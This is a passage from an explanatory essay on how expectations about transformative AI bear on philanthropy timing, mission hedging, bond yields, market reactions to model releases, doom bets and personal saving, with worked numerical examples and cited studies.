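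The Ramsey rule shows where the gain could come from. In the earlier example, a saver needed 4 per cent interest, half of it to make up for her impatience and her risk of death. A foundation that cares equally about people at every date is not impatient, and it can outlive its founder. It needs only the other 2 per cent, because later people will be richer and need its help less. If it also earns 4 per cent, the extra 2 per cent compounds, and over a century it multiplies the good the money can do by about seven.

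A 1 per cent yearly chance that a government will seize the fund and a 1 per cent yearly chance that its trustees will abandon the founder's aims would together cancel this advantage almost exactly. Donors can reduce the second risk by giving their money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose, but then they can't correct that purpose if it turns out to be mistaken.

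The best time to give also depends on other donors' plans. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models people who fund the same public good but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest cases, impatient donors provide all the funding at first, and patient donors take over later. For example, a patient donor who planned to give a laboratory $1 million this year could save the money if an impatient donor would cover the same costs, then give it in a year when the impatient donor has nothing left.

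Investing now to give later is harder to defend when the goal is preventing extinction. A donor who wants to help poor people can compare the growth of an investment with the rising cost of helping them, but *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The money also has to be spent before the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, however much it could grow by waiting.

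### Spending during the intelligence explosion

The philosopher William MacAskill favours spending most philanthropic money while AI is rapidly improving itself, rather than before or after. He and the researcher Tom Davidson make the case for this in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast episode. They think a donor who invests with this in mind could plausibly see returns of 10 to 100 times.

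Charities often struggle to hire enough good people, but AI that could fully replace human researchers would remove this limit. A donor could then direct large numbers of AI researchers to work on defences against engineered diseases, or on neglected questions in ethics. Donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains". MacAskill worries that the plan could fail if donors need years of learning from real projects to give well, because extra AI labour can't shorten that time.

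Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that donors who wait will provide a smaller share of funding because many others will have money by then. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow along with the patient donor's. In Carol N's example, someone who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all funding. If the same donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, others may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor will provide about 1 per cent. A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N recommends 30 to 50 per cent.

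Whether waiting is a mistake in this example depends on how fast the cause runs out of good projects. Total funding rises from $2 billion to $1,010 billion, or about 505-fold. If each 1 per cent of extra funding lowers the value of another dollar by *σ* per cent, a dollar that grows tenfold will do

10 / 505^*σ*

times as much good as it would have done now. With *σ* at 1, which is Carol N's assumption that impact equals a donor's share of funding, the result is 0.02. With *σ* at 0.5, it is about 0.45. Waiting becomes better only if *σ* is below about 0.37. That could happen if AI researchers kept finding new projects almost as good as the old ones, which is roughly what MacAskill hopes for.

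Carol N also argues that giving now creates better opportunities later, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust. Some opportunities expire. *We need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before the American midterm elections of November 2026, argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not. Money that donors held back can no longer affect those elections.

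Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on Carol N's post, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He expects that by the time donors spend their savings, humanity will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. He thinks it's fine to save for one's own use.

Carol N traces much of the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so that reaching one of the best matters more than merely surviving. Suppose that, without the donor, surviving humans would create a future only 1 per cent as good as the best possible one. Preventing extinction would then preserve only that 1 per cent, while resources under her control later could produce nearly their full value. Giving now would be about as good as saving, rather than 100 times as good as in the earlier calculation. But she could also spend money now on improving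 the future instead of on preventing extinction, as Kokotajlo suggests, and that might still be better than waiting.

Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks present opportunities could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Someone giving $10,000 will not use them up, though a billionaire might.

### Investing for the worlds where money does most good

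A donor who waits can choose investments that will pay most when her money is most useful, a strategy called mission hedging. A climate charity, for instance, could buy shares in oil companies so that it would have more to spend if the world burned more oil. According to *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Roth Tran proved in 2019 that, under fairly weak assumptions, philanthropists should invest more in companies they consider harmful than they would for profit alone.

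For AI, suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund doubles in both cases, while an AI fund triples if progress is fast and only keeps its value if progress is slow. Both funds double on average. If a dollar does 4 units of good when progress is fast and 1 unit when it is slow, each dollar invested does on average

- 0.5 × 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 5 units of good in the ordinary fund
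- 0.5 × 3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 6.5 units in the AI fund.

If money were instead four times as useful when progress was slow, the ordinary fund would still do 5 units of good but the AI fund would do only 3.5. A donor therefore has to know whether her money would do more good when progress is fast or when it is slow. Fast progress makes safety work more urgent, but it may leave too little time to do it.

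*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* doubts that AI shares would track AI progress closely enough. Across dozens of industries over about 40 years, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In most cases it tested, a donor did better by borrowing to buy more of a diversified portfolio. Its evidence is old, with AI benchmark data ending in 2019 and forecasts from April 2022. The analysis also relies on an assumption, which the author admits to having "basically made up", about how useful money would be at different rates of progress.

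Carol N's point about other donors is a further reason for caution. If most of the money for AI safety is in AI shares, an 80 per cent fall in their price would shrink a $400 billion pool to $80 billion. Each remaining dollar would then be five times as large a share of the total. A donor who had invested in something else could then make more difference, provided that the fall in share prices didn't also mean that AI had become less dangerous.

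## How do investors and savers act when they expect the world to change or end?

People's financial decisions are some evidence of what they expect to happen, just as a donor's decision to fill her portfolio with AI shares is some evidence of what she expects AI to do. Anyone who believed money would soon be useless should save less, borrow more and refuse to lend at ordinary interest rates. Economists have looked for this behaviour in bond markets, among people who feared nuclear war, and in a religious group that expected the world to end on a particular Saturday.

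### What interest rates should reveal

A bond's real yield is the yearly return, after inflation, that a buyer gets by holding it until it pays out. Under the Ramsey rule, people who expect to be much richer or dead want a higher real yield to lend. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule to question forecasts that AGI was near. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly wrong.

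*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a later version of the argument, defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. It uses interest rates rather than share prices to gauge investors' expectations, because the two outcomes could push share prices in opposite directions.

They also tested whether growth and real interest rates move together. They measured real yields directly from inflation-linked bonds, using data for the United States from 1999, Britain from 1985, Australia from 1995 and Canada from 1991. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. They found similar results for a wider set of 89 countries, where they estimated real yields by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields.

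The record is short, however. By 2022, the American data contained only one complete 20-year period without overlaps. Chow and his co-authors therefore also looked at changes in growth forecasts and at bursts of valuable patents, and again found that higher expected growth raised long-term rates. Some earlier researchers had found a weak or even negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates, and high interest rates slow growth in the short run. The larger problem is that none of these countries grew at anything like 30 per cent a year, so the evidence covers a tiny part of the range of growth rates that matters.

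*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth gives people more of what they already have, each extra unit becomes less useful, but if it brings new goods, they may want more money later. Someone who expects an effective treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a reason to save for it, however cheap food becomes, and would accept a low interest rate.

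### What a real yield of 3 per cent implies

Suppose that investors would accept a real yield *r* if they were sure that money would stay useful. They then come to think there is a chance *q* that it will be useless to them before a bond pays out in *n* years, because they will be dead or have everything they want. They will pay only 1 − *q* times as much for the bond as before, so its yield *y* rises until

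1 + *y* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*)

With *r* at 2 per cent, the yields are:

| Chance that money becomes useless before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 28.4% | 10.1% |

A 10 per cent chance of the world ending within 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond. Bond prices could therefore show little sign of a risk that most people would consider enormous.

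American real yields have risen a good deal. The 10-year real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, 1.06 percentage points higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 20-year real yield averaged 2.92 per cent in September, up from 2.50 per cent in May (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was around 3 per cent in August, close to its highest in 18 years (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

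If *r* is 2 per cent, these yields would fit about an 8 per cent chance that money becomes useless within ten years, and a 25 per cent chance within 30. If *r* is 3 per cent, they would fit a chance of zero. Nobody can observe *r*, and it changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2000, American ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded more than 4 per cent, and hardly any investors were worried about superintelligence.

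The formula also leaves out people who expect to need money badly. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that money will be useless and a 5 per cent chance that they will lose their wages, which would make each dollar three times as useful. The average usefulness of a future dollar is then 0.85 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1, and the yield stays at 2 per cent. Even so, yields of about 3 per cent are hard to reconcile with investors believing that money has an even chance of becoming useless by 2036, because the fear of poverty would have to double the average usefulness of a dollar in all the other futures.

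### Why yields rose in 2026

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, rather than compensation for higher expected inflation. But real yields can rise for many reasons. Robertson reports that large technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, while the American government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion. Lenders could demand better terms from all these borrowers. Investors also expected central banks to raise interest rates.

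AI raises interest rates when companies borrow to build data centres, but this borrowing doesn't require anyone to believe in a singularity. A company would borrow in the same way to build hotels. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) also casts doubt on whether this borrowing has much effect on government bonds, because investors have started to treat AI companies' debt less like government debt.

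Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of the year's rise in the ten-year real yield is about 0.2 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, that would mean investors expected growth to be 0.2 points a year faster, which would make the economy 2 per cent larger after a decade. The same 0.2-point rise would also fit if investors saw an added 2 per cent chance that money becomes useless within ten years.

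Changes in bond yields suggest that central banks mattered more than distant hopes or fears. Over the year to early December, the ordinary two-year yield rose by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year yield by only 0.96. Investors worried about the 2030s would have had little reason to demand a higher yield on a loan that ends in 2028. In October, yields fell sharply as AI shares dropped and investors rushed to buy safe bonds, and in November they rose again on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates, as MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports.

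### Bond prices around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tries to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by looking at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors thought that faster AI progress meant explosive growth or extinction.

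To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time when they looked at the 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 per cent, which is too high to rule out luck.

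They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. After 17 of the releases, forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer, and after 13 they moved it further away. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to signal faster progress. For the shorter window, the chance of such a result was below 1 per cent.

This pattern is harder to dismiss than the overall fall, but the sample is small. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period contained only about 800, so most days count towards several releases. Leaving out any one release made little difference to the results, though leaving out certain combinations of two or three made them statistically insignificant.

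The simplest interpretation is also hard to believe. It implies that investors responded to news of faster-than-expected AI progress by lowering either their forecast of consumption growth or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or post-scarcity. In a standard model where one typical investor represents everyone, an average release would have lowered the growth forecast by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the estimated chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 releases had this effect and none of it wore off, the total drop would be about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome.

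An extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day equally worthless to investors, so if a release changed only the chance of extinction, both prices would change in the same proportion. Ordinary long-term bonds gained more than linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation, though the difference was only marginally significant.

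Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that allow investors to expect faster growth:

- AI's gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind and save more.
- The gains may go to rich households, who save much of what they receive and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

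The price of insuring against an American government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is weak evidence against the last of these explanations. The first explanation fits Caleb Maresca's later model, in which safe interest rates are low during an AI boom. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets also rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. If the model is right, low bond yields are not evidence that investors doubt AGI.

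Whether a company lets anyone download a model or keeps it on its own computers also seems to affect yields. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate the gains and open ones to spread them, but there have been so few releases that the difference could have many other explanations.

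### Why believers may not move prices

Perhaps few bond traders have thought about superintelligence. Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not appeared in interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The US government bond market is worth about $32 trillion, so even a group of believers with $100 billion would own less than a third of 1 per cent of it.

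A small group of investors can sometimes move a market by borrowing to place larger bets. An investor who expects yields to rise can sell borrowed long-term bonds and buy them back after their prices fall. This bet pays as soon as enough other investors start to expect a singularity, which could be years before one happens. If they stay sceptical for too long, the profit may be of little use, either because everyone is about to die or because machines already provide everything.

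Waiting is also risky. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment falls from 3 to 2 per cent, its price rises by 34 per cent. Someone who had borrowed heavily to bet against such bonds might be ruined, even if they were right about AI. This risk makes it more plausible that market prices don't reflect what well-informed people believe. But it doesn't show that the people who disagree with the market are well informed, and most investors who think prices are wrong are mistaken.

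Bond prices are also weak evidence about AI for the more basic reason that they reflect investors' expectations, and investors have often failed to foresee drastic change. In 1938, two years before Germany defeated France, French shares had fallen less than British ones.

### Bets in which the loser is paid first

An ordinary bet on human extinction makes no sense for the pessimist, who can't collect after winning. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, or if somebody who controls an AI uses it to end the world on purpose.

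Caplan's money doubles in a little under 13 years, so the yearly real interest rate *i* is given by

(1 + *i*)^12.96 = 2

which makes *i* about 5.5 per cent. Caplan described the bet as mainly one on real interest rates staying below that level.

The terms also imply a break-even chance of doom, which is about 43 per cent if both men could otherwise lend or borrow at a real rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $114 by 2030, so Caplan gains on average if his chance of receiving the $200 is above 57 per cent, and Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of doom is above 43 per cent. But if Yudkowsky's alternative was a loan at 10 per cent after inflation, he would have owed $344 by 2030, so the bet would save him money even if he thought doom was impossible. The economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that, apart from the public debate, the bet was "really just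 a loan".

Yudkowsky said that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had won every bet he made, so Yudkowsky thought it would be useful to have Caplan bet on humanity's survival. The stake of $100 over 13 years was also too small to reveal much about either man's beliefs.

A second bet was more expensive for the pessimist. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says he has paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Since less than four years remained, the real interest rate is more than 18.9 per cent a year. If Colburn could have borrowed at 3 per cent after inflation, he gains on average only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above about 44 per cent. Few people would accept such a loan unless they urgently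 needed cash or seriously believed they wouldn't have to repay it.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, though he thinks anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. But someone who is only very worried wouldn't necessarily do so. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone will be dead in four years. If she borrows $1 at a real rate of 10 per cent, she will owe $1.46 if she survives, or about $1.02 on average, so she loses slightly by borrowing. At a real rate of 3 per cent, borrowing is worthwhile. With logarithmic utility, and treating now and later as two equal periods with the same income, she should borrow about 11 per cent of her present income. Beyond that, the 70 per cent chance of having to live with the debt outweighs the benefit of spending more now. Massive borrowing makes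 sense only for people who are nearly certain of doom, and they would have to find a willing lender.

People who bet on explosive growth can collect their winnings afterward, because they expect to be alive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet in which William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The terms exclude a rebound from a recession, and only humans count toward the population.

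Odds of four to one imply a 20 per cent chance of a boom, but only if money is equally useful whoever wins. If each dollar would be half as useful in a boom, the bet favours MacAskill's side only if it thinks the chance is above a third. MacAskill's own winnings would go to charity, so for him the relevant question is how useful donations would be by then. Losing would also be less painful for Moll and Ho, because they would pay only in a boom, when they would probably be richer.

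### Savers who feared nuclear war

During the Cold War, people had reason to doubt that they would live to spend their savings. In 1986, the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save a smaller share of their income when the clock was closer to midnight. Slemrod later found that people also saved less in countries where more of them expected a world war. In 1993, he and the political scientist Bruce Russett reported that, in a survey of individuals, a reduced expectation of nuclear war was associated with higher personal saving.

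These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but there are good reasons to doubt that fear explains much. The *Bulletin* moved the clock only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so many other changes over those decades could produce the same correlation. Differences between countries could also reflect their pensions, taxes and the age of their populations. Even if a tenth of a country's people became so frightened that they stopped saving altogether, a national saving rate of 10 per cent would fall only to about 9. Americans also saved less and less of their income through the 1990s, contrary to the theory, after the *Bulletin* set the clock in 1991 to 17 minutes to midnight, the safest setting in its history.

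Beliefs about ordinary death provide better evidence because they differ from person to person. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle surveyed people about their chances of survival, and reported in 2019 that the young underestimate their chances while the old overestimate theirs. In a standard model of saving over a lifetime, these mistakes make young people save 26 per cent less than they would with accurate beliefs, and make retired people spend their savings 27 per cent more slowly. In the survey, people with more distorted beliefs also saved differently, even after the researchers allowed for income and attitudes to risk. So people seem to act on their beliefs about survival, although some other trait could affect both their beliefs and their saving.

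### People who have stopped saving

Some people who work on the dangers of AI say they no longer save for retirement. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't pay into a pension because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told the magazine that everything might be fully automated before he could use the money. In the formula for the value of saving, Soares expects *s* (the chance of being alive) to be small, and Hendrycks also doubts that *m* (the usefulness of extra spending) will be large.

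Two remarks to a journalist don't show how common this is, even among AI researchers, and journalists are less likely to report on a researcher who keeps paying into her pension. She may also be acting consistently with her fears. Chow and his co-authors cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. If such a researcher had logarithmic utility and would live later only on her savings, she should save 0.9/1.9 of what she has, or about 47 per cent, instead of the half she would save without that risk. That difference is too small to notice, so normal saving is compatible with a level of fear that most people would find alarming.

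Stopping saving altogether, rather than saving less, suggests a much stronger belief that the world will change or end, or that the saver has other money. Someone with valuable shares in an AI company can give up a pension without losing much. A clearer test would offer people so much money for waiting that refusing would make sense only if they were nearly certain the world would change or end first.

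Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any later amount. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the world to end but had not set that date, were generally willing to wait for about $7.

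Turning down $500 to take $5 makes sense only for someone who thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the $500 will be any use. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that Camping's followers were just impatient or distrusted the researchers. The sums were small, but few studies have measured belief in the end of the world so directly. The followers evidently meant what they said about the world ending, though they were wrong.

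AI researchers know far more about AI than Camping knew about Judgment Day, so their forecasts deserve more weight. But that weight comes from their knowledge and arguments, not from how they save. If a researcher gives up a pension, her choice shows that she is sincere, but it is not further evidence about when AGI will arrive or what it will do to money.
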